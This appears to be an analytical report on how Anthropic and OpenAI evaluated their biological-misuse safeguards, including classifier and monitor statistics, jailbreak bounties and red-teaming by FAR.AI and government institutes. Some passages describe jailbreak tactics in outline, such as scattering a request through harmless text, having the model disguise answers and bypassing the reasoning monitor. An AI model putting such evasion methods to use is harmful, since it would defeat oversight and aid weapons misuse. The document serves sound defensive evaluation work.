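Anthropic next tested the classifiers against known jailbreaks. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with a variety of known techniques to make about 10,000 examples, leaving out disguises so complex that even a helpful-only model could not answer. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the examples, so about 30 got through. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because it contains only 25 underlying questions, and it includes only techniques that Anthropic already knew about. The result is good evidence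 that copying an old jailbreak from the internet, which a novice would probably try first, would rarely work, but it is little evidence of how well the classifiers would block new jailbreaks.

Anthropic also tested its classifiers on attacks that people had written during an earlier bug bounty, keeping only those that had drawn out at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. An older set of classifiers, which had held up well in thousands of hours of human attacks, blocked 93.1% of them, while the new classifiers blocked 98.3%.

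This comparison mattered because Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones people had attacked most heavily and set them to produce fewer false positives. Either change could have weakened them. The bounty test suggests that neither did, at least against those attacks. But the attackers had been trying to beat the older system, so the test did not include attacks adapted to the new one.

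To test retraining, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from human red teaming and divided them by date. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, and building the new classifier took less than an hour. Splitting the data by date sensibly imitates real use, in which a developer has to stop new attacks knowing only past ones. But both halves came from the same red-teaming programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a newcomer's attacks would.

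Retraining made the classifier block more legitimate questions. On a set of difficult biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, the false-positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reverse much of this increase by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology to the training data. Otherwise, each repair could make the system slightly less useful to biologists.

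### How well OpenAI's layers performed

OpenAI measured each layer separately. It first tested the model without the topic classifier or the monitor, using two sets of prompts. People with biosafety-related PhDs wrote the harder set to try to get forbidden information. The other set was a filtered selection of risky and borderline prompts similar to those real users send. The table gives the share of safe answers that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

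| Model | Prompts from biosafety PhDs | Prompts resembling real use |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

The GPT-5 models clearly improved on o3. Unsafe answers to the experts' prompts fell from 17.1% to 7.9%. The comparison with ChatGPT agent is less clear, because GPT-5 did better on the experts' prompts but slightly worse on those resembling real use. OpenAI did not give the size of either set, so the smaller difference may be chance. The small GPT-5 model was safer than the large one on both sets. Even the best of these models gave unsafe answers to about one in sixteen of the hardest prompts, which is why OpenAI did not rely on training alone.

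For the other two layers, OpenAI reported recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant content that a classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant. Tuning a classifier to raise one usually lowers the other, and OpenAI favoured recall.

On prompts and answers that resembled ordinary traffic, the topic classifier recognised biology with a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. Its low precision does little harm, since a wrongly flagged conversation only gets a second check. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, so it missed about one in six dangerous items, and about one in three of its alarms were false. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by filling it with jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor and with borderline cases between the two dual-use categories. Biology experts labelled each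 example.

The monitor would therefore probably miss less in ordinary use. Its precision is harder to predict, because it depends on how common dangerous content is. If 10 in every 10,000 biology conversations were dangerous, a monitor that caught 84% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 8 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, a precision of about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI needed human reviewers before banning people.

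OpenAI did not repeat its tests of the topic classifier and monitor for GPT-5 because it reused both. It therefore assumed that the monitor would do equally well on GPT-5's answers. But safe completions were designed to produce more partial answers on sensitive subjects, and these are close to the boundary where the monitor's classification is hardest.

### How far the layers multiply

OpenAI's figures make a rough calculation possible. ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the experts' prompts. To catch such an answer, the topic classifier has to recognise it as biology, and then the monitor has to recognise it as dangerous. If all the layers fail independently, the share of hard prompts that get through is:

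0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

That is about 2.4%, or one prompt in 42. The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives about 1.5%. If each attempt is also independent of the others, the chance of ten dangerous answers in a row is about 6 in 100 million billion. This calculation fits the threat model because the companies expected a novice to need dozens of answers.

However, an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. Someone who could retry without limit would collect 30 dangerous answers in about 1,270 attempts, which is feasible over several weeks. During those attempts, the system would catch about 120 other dangerous answers. Even under these favourable assumptions, much of the protection comes from noticing the failed attempts and banning the account.

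The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that attempts are independent, which doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak. Suppose that 2.4% of jailbreak strategies work every time and the rest never work. A prompt that uses a randomly chosen strategy still succeeds 2.4% of the time, so a test that measured only the average would give the same result as before. But an attacker who finds a working strategy can use it to get answers to all 30 questions. If p is a strategy's success rate, the chance that a randomly chosen strategy succeeds k times in a row is the average of pᵏ over all strategies. This is never lower than the kth power of the average p, and it can be as high as the average p itself.

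Attackers drop strategies that fail and copy those that work. The success rate that matters for safety is therefore that of the best strategy someone can find, which an average over a fixed set of prompts can't measure. Both companies paid people to search for that strategy.

The layers may also fail together. A disguise that hides a dangerous request from the model may hide it from the monitor too, so the dangerous requests that the model answers could be the ones the monitor is most likely to miss. Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding layers one at a time and testing them on the same sample of red-teaming prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%. Adding an output classifier stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks,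 which reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Those percentages can be compared because they come from the same prompts. OpenAI's percentages come from different tests, so strictly they cannot be multiplied together. The model was tested on experts' attacks, the topic classifier on something like ordinary traffic, and the monitor on its past mistakes and borderline cases. The correct figure depends on how often the topic classifier and monitor catch the answers that the model wrongly gives to the experts' prompts. It could be lower than 2.4%, because the monitor's test was unusually hard and the system checks each exchange at several points. It could be higher if disguised biology is harder to recognise than undisguised biology.

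Anthropic's results varied widely with the choice of test. Refusal training alone let through 14% of the prompts in that comparison, but 86% in another of the paper's tests. One reason for the gap is that the comparison used prompts from human red teamers, many of whom had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guards, so the answers no longer counted as harmful. The other test used machine-made attacks, which Anthropic had filtered to keep those that worked on a helpful-only model.

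### False positives and cost

A system could block every attempt at biological misuse by refusing to discuss biology, so the number of attacks it blocks means little without the number of harmless requests it refuses. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in Anthropic's first prototype, which held up well against human attackers but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic could not have sold a system with that refusal rate.

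An improved version, which guarded against chemical weapons, let through 4.4% of machine-generated attacks, compared with 86% with refusal training alone, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. The researchers set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within those limits. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation, partly because every conversation now involved three models instead of one.

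The average rate doesn't show which users are affected. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, warns that long, complicated instructions can trigger the filters. Encoded data, including the identifiers that label versions of code, sometimes triggers them too, because it can resemble an attempt to hide a message. The page advises developers whose products don't need biology to avoid the subject where they can, and those whose products do need it to ask about exemptions.

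It also suggests sending blocked requests to the older Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 runs under ASL-2, so the protection on that route depends on whether the capability tests assessed the model correctly.

When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it said that it had cut false positives to a tenth of the level it first described and to half the level at the launch of Opus 4, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI published the precision of its monitor rather than a refusal rate for ordinary traffic, so its false positives cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses because it prioritized recall.

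### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026 Anthropic published a redesign to address weaknesses in the classifiers and reduce the cost of running them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier did not recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which looked harmless to an output classifier that had not seen the question.

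These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A novice using either would get much less reliable help. The large difference between the two was a concern because it suggested that attackers might find other disguises that weakened the model less.

The researchers first switched to an exchange classifier, a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It is harder to fool with a disguised answer because the question usually contains the explanation of the disguise. In human red teaming, the number of serious weaknesses found per query fell by more than half. But a fairly large model now had to read every answer, which raised computing costs by 50%.

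They then split the work between two classifiers. A small one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which made the final decision. Because a false alarm at the first stage led only to a second check, the researchers could make the small classifier very sensitive without annoying users. OpenAI's topic classifier uses the same principle, but it looks for a subject rather than signs of an attack.

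Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read and written so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score at each token:

p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) stands for the activations at token *t*, and w and b are the values that the probe learns. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes could match a classifier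 2% of the size of the guarded model.

Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger it. They also changed how training penalised its mistakes. When an answer begins harmlessly and becomes dangerous later, the whole answer is labelled harmful, so ordinary training would push the probe to give the harmless beginning a high score too. The new method gives most weight to the parts of the answer that the probe scores as most harmful, so it can still give the beginning a low score.

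In the final system, the probe runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination worked better than either alone. On a set of red-teaming conversations, the probe's predictions were less correlated with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' predictions were with each other. Guards that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes and fail together.

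| System | Computing cost relative to separate classifiers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper highlights a fortyfold reduction in computation, measured against the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four. Compared with the earlier separate classifiers, the reduction is still almost thirtyfold. Anthropic put the final system's computation at about 1% of that needed to run Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the improved classifiers of 2025. Using so little computation makes it easier to add safeguards to more models and to keep the safeguards running on all of them.

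Anthropic reported an 87% drop in refusals from its original classifiers, comparing the 0.05% rate it measured over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic with the 0.38% rate from the 2025 research. The drop is only about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the table, and the final system refused slightly more requests than the two intermediate designs. Most users would rarely notice refusals at a rate of one in 2,000 requests.

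Biologists may notice more false alarms than other users do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The exchange classifier checks those requests again, but the probe still accounts for more than half of the final score.

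## Public jailbreak challenges and paid bounties

Automated tests mostly reuse known attacks. To find out whether people could invent better ones, Anthropic and OpenAI set lists of forbidden questions and offered money to anyone who could get a safeguarded model to answer them. Anthropic has published detailed results from several of these contests, but OpenAI appears to have published none.

### Anthropic's invited programme

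Anthropic held its first large contest before it deployed any of the new classifiers. It ran for two months through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

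The entrants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had chosen questions whose answers would not themselves be hazardous. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. Anthropic told the entrants how the system was built, and for most of the contest it let them revise each report once after learning which answers had passed. It paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of passing answers, and $95,000 in all.

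Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. One report at first seemed to contain all ten answers, but it had benefited from the programming error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

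Anthropic's figure of more than 3,000 hours of attacks is conservative. The researchers estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, using usage logs calibrated against entrants' own reports, which they warned might have inflated the estimate. More importantly, the prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so the contest did not show that a usable classifier could resist determined attackers.

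The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues published the partial results but used a simple model to argue that partial success is much less useful to an attacker. The best entrant had obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

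That calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, but in the contest they were not. Only four reports contained the answer that was hardest to extract from the model, while more than 30 contained the easiest. An attacker who could find the few hardest answers in a library would need the model only for the others, so Willison's objection has some merit.

### The public challenge of February 2025

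From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer set of classifiers, which refused far fewer harmless requests. This challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and entrants had to pass them in order. They got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

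No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that the team had a universal jailbreak. It considered another entrant's method borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the approach for some other questions. The other two entrants' jailbreaks did not meet its definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

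Entrants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 chats. The number of participants is less clear. Anthropic's announcement of the results describes 339 jailbreakers, but its chart and its later safeguards report both give 339 as the number who passed the first question. That figure excludes anyone who failed the first question, so the success rate among all participants was probably lower than 4 in 339.

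The time the four winners needed is more informative. According to Anthropic, each spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. A method that worked on early questions did not simply carry over to later ones. Entrants who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker would have no grader and could check an answer only by trying to follow it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could fix weaknesses and investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers.

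Anthropic argued that the jailbreaks also made the answers worse. The grader gave a point for each expected detail, and passing answers averaged 4.8 points over the eight questions, against 7.0 for a helpful-only model. But Anthropic acknowledged that entrants moved to the next level as soon as they passed. This kept their scores close to the pass marks, which averaged 4.4. On the second question, passing answers outscored the helpful-only model. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much detail the winners could have obtained if Anthropic had asked for more.

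The two contests don't show whether the newer classifiers were beaten because of their lower refusal rate, because the contests also differed in their questions, feedback and entrants. The results were also close, since one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is not very different from none in 4,720.

Neither contest tested the smaller biological-misuse classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that it could not guarantee these would be as robust as the classifiers tested, and that a real attacker's questions might be easier or harder to get answered than the contest questions.

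### From a launch test to a standing bounty

Anthropic tested a version closer to the final one in May 2025, when it invited experienced red teamers, including people from the earlier programme, to attack its updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. The contest closed on 18 May, four days before the release of Opus 4.

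Anthropic reported that this bounty and its other red teaming had found several methods of extracting forbidden information. Most produced answers much worse than an unguarded model's, but Anthropic described a small number as potentially effective and said it had a remedy for each. It did not publish the number of entrants, the hours they spent or the number of jailbreaks, so this contest is one of the hardest to assess, even though it is the most relevant to the release decision.

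On the day Opus 4 came out, Anthropic moved the entrants to a new bounty programme for that model, and the programme became ongoing. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums. Payments ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, rising with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer and the quality of the answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top payment would make $520 an hour.

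Only winners earn that much, and entrants can't know in advance whether they will win. Averaged over all the hours entrants spent, Anthropic paid about $15 an hour in the public challenge and about $20 in the invited programme. The payment curve reduces the risk of going unrewarded by paying for partial success, which Anthropic says helps keep people taking part.

By February 2026 the top payment was $45,000, or $900 an hour on the same assumption. Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a guarded model, where they may try jailbreaks only on eight biological questions that Anthropic provides. Anthropic can monitor their attempts and train its classifiers on them. Hackers in the programme have found jailbreaks, but Anthropic has not said how many. Anthropic also said it generally runs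 a separate bounty before major changes to the classifiers.

### Results for the newer classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues published results from contests on four classifier designs, ranging from separate input and output classifiers to the final two-stage system with a probe. Each contest used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with top payments between $25,000 and $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

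| Classifier design | Queries by entrants | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None at full detail |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

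Entrants reported that the four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Entrants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

The row for the two-stage system uses a different standard from those for the other three designs. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that no single jailbreak of this system answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. For the other three designs, a jailbreak had to give only half that detail. According to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

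The paper describes the final system as the most robust of the four, but the single high-risk vulnerability that entrants found in 198,000 queries is weak evidence for that ranking. If the system had been as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, entrants would have found about 3.7 on average, and they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs combined, where entrants found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for the separate classifiers.

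The contests changed along with the classifiers. For the two-stage systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave entrants the old ones, with their marking schemes, for practice. It moved money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. These changes probably made entrants more effective, which would count in favour of the newer classifiers, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones.

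### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI announced its first biological bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, in a new conversation, got the model to answer all ten of a set of biological and chemical questions. The first team to get all ten answered using several different prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI might make smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI vetted the entrants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all their prompts, findings and communications and the model's answers.

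The GPT-5 bounty had the same prizes and number of questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added a requirement that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. This fits OpenAI's safeguards, since an attacker who gets answers but triggers the monitor may soon lose the account. It also means that if OpenAI reported no winner, a prompt could still have got all ten answers but triggered moderation.

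OpenAI's bounty testing began on 29 July for ChatGPT agent, twelve days after its release, and on 16 September for GPT-5, forty days after its release. The bounties could help OpenAI improve its safeguards but could not have informed its decisions to release the models. Anthropic's bounty of May 2025 came shortly before the launch of its model.

In April 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and limited it to its Codex Desktop application. The top prize was still $25,000, but OpenAI no longer listed a fixed prize for using several prompts. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme, added GPT-5.6, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. From 28 July, only GPT-5.6 was in scope.

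There seem to be no public results for any of these bounties. When OpenAI announced the larger reward, it did not say whether anyone had won an earlier prize, how many people had entered or how long they had spent. The increase does not show what happened either, since OpenAI might have doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded, because too few people had tried, or because the new model seemed more dangerous. The bounties therefore provide no public evidence of how well the safeguards resisted attacks.

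OpenAI's original rules also set a narrower target than its threat model suggests. An attacker who probes the model for weeks or months could use a different prompt for every question, but the $10,000 prize for doing this was less than half the prize for a single prompt that worked on every question. Both prizes went only to the first to succeed, so an entrant who suspected that others were ahead had less reason to keep trying. Anthropic's standing programme, by contrast, pays for every new universal jailbreak.

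### What a contest can show

A successful attack proves that someone can break the safeguards, and the time it took roughly indicates how hard that is. A contest that nobody wins is harder to interpret, because a little more work might have succeeded. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate which success rates a run of failures can rule out.

Suppose that entrants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

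P(none) = e^(−rT)

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours falls to 5% when rT is about 3. T hours without a success therefore rule out rates above about 3/T at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The final system in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues survived about 1,700 hours, which is compatible with one universal jailbreak for about every 570 hours of work (1,700 divided by 3).

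One person working full time would take about 14 weeks to put in 570 hours, and a hundred people could do it in less than a day. To lower the limit to one success per 10,000 hours, entrants would have to work for 30,000 hours without a success. The same method gives a limit of about one high-risk vulnerability per 370 hours if the one that someone found is counted.

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower. The formula also treats everyone's hours as equal, although skill at jailbreaking varies widely. If one person in a hundred can break the system in 50 hours and the rest never will, the number of skilled entrants matters far more than the total hours. The rule of three also applies to people. None of the 183 active entrants in the invited programme succeeded, which is compatible with up to one in 61 similar people being able to succeed under the same conditions.

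Even the pessimistic limits are fairly reassuring about a novice acting alone, since the hours in these contests came mostly from people with experience and feedback. The limits are less reassuring about published universal jailbreaks, because one skilled person can produce one.

### Who enters and what they could earn elsewhere

The companies select their entrants, partly for trustworthiness, and require most of them to keep their findings secret, which gives jailbreakers who want to publish a reason to stay away. People with more resources, like the experts who broke the two-stage system with automated tools, may also stay away. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also had the advantage of direct access to the classifiers' scores, which Anthropic does not list among the terms of its bounty.

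Anthropic acknowledged that its bounty programme would become less effective if universal jailbreaks sold for more than it paid, so it watched for black-market sales and tracked the number of active hackers. It also argued that few people have a reason to beat classifiers that block only a narrow set of subjects, since most jailbreakers want something else and legitimate scientists can request an exemption. This should make public jailbreaks rarer, but it also means fewer people test the classifiers for their own purposes and reveal weaknesses by accident.

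The right price for a universal biological jailbreak is uncertain, but OpenAI's top payment for exceptional findings in its ordinary security bounty is more than three times its reward for one. OpenAI raised that top payment to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Someone who could do either kind of work would have a financial reason to look for security flaws.

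### Grading and secrecy

Anthropic's graders compare an answer with a list of details that a helpful-only model often gives. An answer therefore scores well if it resembles that model's answers, which may be wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful entrants in the invited programme had mainly exploited the grading. Some asked harmless-sounding versions of the questions, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. The researchers concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

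This makes the classifiers look stronger, but the entrants had found an easier way to earn money than defeating them, so the contest did not fully measure how hard that would have been. Entrants also earned nothing extra for giving more than half the detail, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that a larger incentive might have produced more powerful attacks. Anthropic later partly addressed this by offering a bonus for detailed answers.

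The automated grader in the public challenge made simpler mistakes, refusing to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic found that corrected marking would have changed 0.26% of all results, and it rechecked the work of the two people who had stopped one question short of finishing. The errors were probably too few to affect the outcome.

The company whose safeguards are being tested makes the harder decisions about what counts as universal or harmful. Anthropic counted one universal jailbreak in the public challenge, although four entrants had obtained detailed answers to every question. A similar dispute arose outside the contests in 2026, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general public information, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

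Outsiders could judge such disputes better if they could see the evidence, but publishing it could spread a working jailbreak. Publishing the number of entrants, the hours they spent and the number who succeeded carries no such risk. Anthropic has released these figures for several contests, and OpenAI could do the same.

### Changes after the contest

A result applies only to the system that people attacked, and developers keep changing their systems, sometimes deliberately to block less. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it described as stricter than ideal, then retrained the biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content. Such a check helps, but it does not replace a new round of attacks by people who know that the classifier now blocks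 fewer requests.

Anthropic noted in May 2025 that few models yet had safeguards of this kind, and that jailbreakers would probably develop techniques against them. The same attack may therefore take less time a year later than it did when the defence was unfamiliar.

Entrants can also attack only the version that the company gives them. The Next Web reported that the classifiers were off on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for eleven months. Anthropic's standing bounty ran during that period, but the hackers were attacking a separate, guarded version and had no way to discover the gap.

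## Testing by invited experts and government institutes

Before launch, both companies let selected people attack their safeguards with more time, help or information than an ordinary user would have. OpenAI recruited biologists and hired outside specialists. Both companies also worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both institutes test the companies' systems under voluntary agreements.

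### ChatGPT agent

Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. All had tested the biological safeguards on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. Each picked a scoring rubric that reflected one of the paths to a weapon in OpenAI's threat model, then tried to get the highest-scoring answers they could. They could combine several conversations in one submission, as a real attacker would.

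The red teamers made 179 submissions. In 110 of them, they thought the conversations were unsafe when taken together. They submitted the other 69 as apparently safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all sixteen before launch by changing the product, changing its moderation, or deciding after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

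OpenAI did not say how many of the sixteen it fixed and how many it allowed. If it allowed an answer that scored above a risk threshold, either the rubric was too strict or the policy was too loose. The red teamers were attacking early versions of the filters, so they probably could have obtained less from the finished product.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the system. It found three partial weaknesses, each of which allowed testers to bypass some layers of protection but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. But it warned that the protection relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which made the monitoring a potential single point of failure. FAR.AI still preferred this design to one that checks only the final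 answer, because a monitor with access to the reasoning can take into account how the model interprets the request.

AISI first attacked o3 behind an earlier version of the safeguards, using questions that OpenAI supplied. It found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds, with OpenAI patching the system between attacks. The jailbreaks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses in the shared safeguards or training rather than quirks of o3. OpenAI said that it had patched all seven and would give AISI the updated system for further testing, so the last patches seem to have gone into the product before AISI tested them.

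### GPT-5

OpenAI ran three campaigns of its own on gpt-5-thinking, with a prototype of the monitor switched on. In one, people with doctorates or studying for them tried to produce harmful conversations with both gpt-5-thinking and o3, then judged which model had behaved more safely. They chose gpt-5-thinking 60% of the time (95% confidence interval, 53.2% to 66.9%). In another, red teamers used one model or the other to try to score as high as possible on ten weapons-related rubrics. The scores were similar, although o3 often disclosed slightly more.

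These gains look modest beside OpenAI's results on a stored set of expert prompts, where unsafe answers fell by more than half between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Unlike a stored prompt, a person can adapt to a new model by trying something else when a prompt fails. The monitor may also have hidden some of the difference between the models in the live campaigns.

The remaining campaign tested the API. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology. About half had considerable experience attacking its models through the API, and it chose the others for their background in computational biology. They worked for ten days and shared discoveries in a chat channel. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one for every eight hours. Most reports contained some prohibited material, but OpenAI judged that only three, or one for every 127 hours, contained specific, actionable information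 of practical use in developing a weapon. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

Gray Swan runs an online arena for attacking AI models. Its red teamers made 28,367 attempts on the same ten rubrics and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and examined ten examples from each. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading errors. In a parallel campaign, people trying to jailbreak the system were blocked every four messages on average.

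Excluding the two grading errors, the monitor caught all 58 remaining examples. By the rule of three, its miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 14 of the 277 reports. This estimate is rough because OpenAI took ten examples from each group regardless of the group's size.

FAR.AI attacked the API for 80 hours over a week. It found several partial weaknesses but no jailbreak that evaded every layer and kept the model's answers good. The one possible way it found past the whole system made the answers much worse. One general technique got past some of the layers and could have extracted some information, though OpenAI expected that using it in practice would have led to action against the account. FAR.AI thought the monitor and the model's own refusals had improved on earlier systems in some respects.

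AISI got further, with information about the monitor's design, its written reasoning and OpenAI's policy on biological content. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's training without making it less capable. The monitor flagged the resulting answers for all but one of these jailbreaks. That one evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI described it as "being patched" in the system card published on launch day.

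In these tests, the model's training failed fairly often, and the monitor stopped nearly everything that got through. This supports FAR.AI's earlier warning about a single point of failure. OpenAI had several layers of safeguards, but against a skilled attacker it relied mostly on the monitor, which AISI had shown could be bypassed.

OpenAI responded that anyone developing such a jailbreak would have triggered many flags along the way and eventually lost the account. This argument is reasonable for the person who develops the jailbreak, but weaker for someone who copies the finished version, because the failed attempts that raise flags happened on another person's account. Until the patch was ready, OpenAI was relying on nobody else finding or publishing the method.

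Some of FAR.AI's findings were also unresolved at launch. OpenAI said it was working on some of them and would strengthen the system after deployment, and that its list of residual risks covered any it had not addressed. But the list consists of broad problems, such as unclear policy boundaries and the difficulty of telling whether a harmful request comes from a developer or one of the developer's users, and does not identify any specific weakness that FAR.AI found.

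### What OpenAI changed

Five weeks after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) described the testing in more detail. AISI had started testing in May and continued through both releases, with meetings about once a week. It submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes to the product, to others with corrections to its policy enforcement, and to others with further classifier training. It also began testing the monitor against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found.

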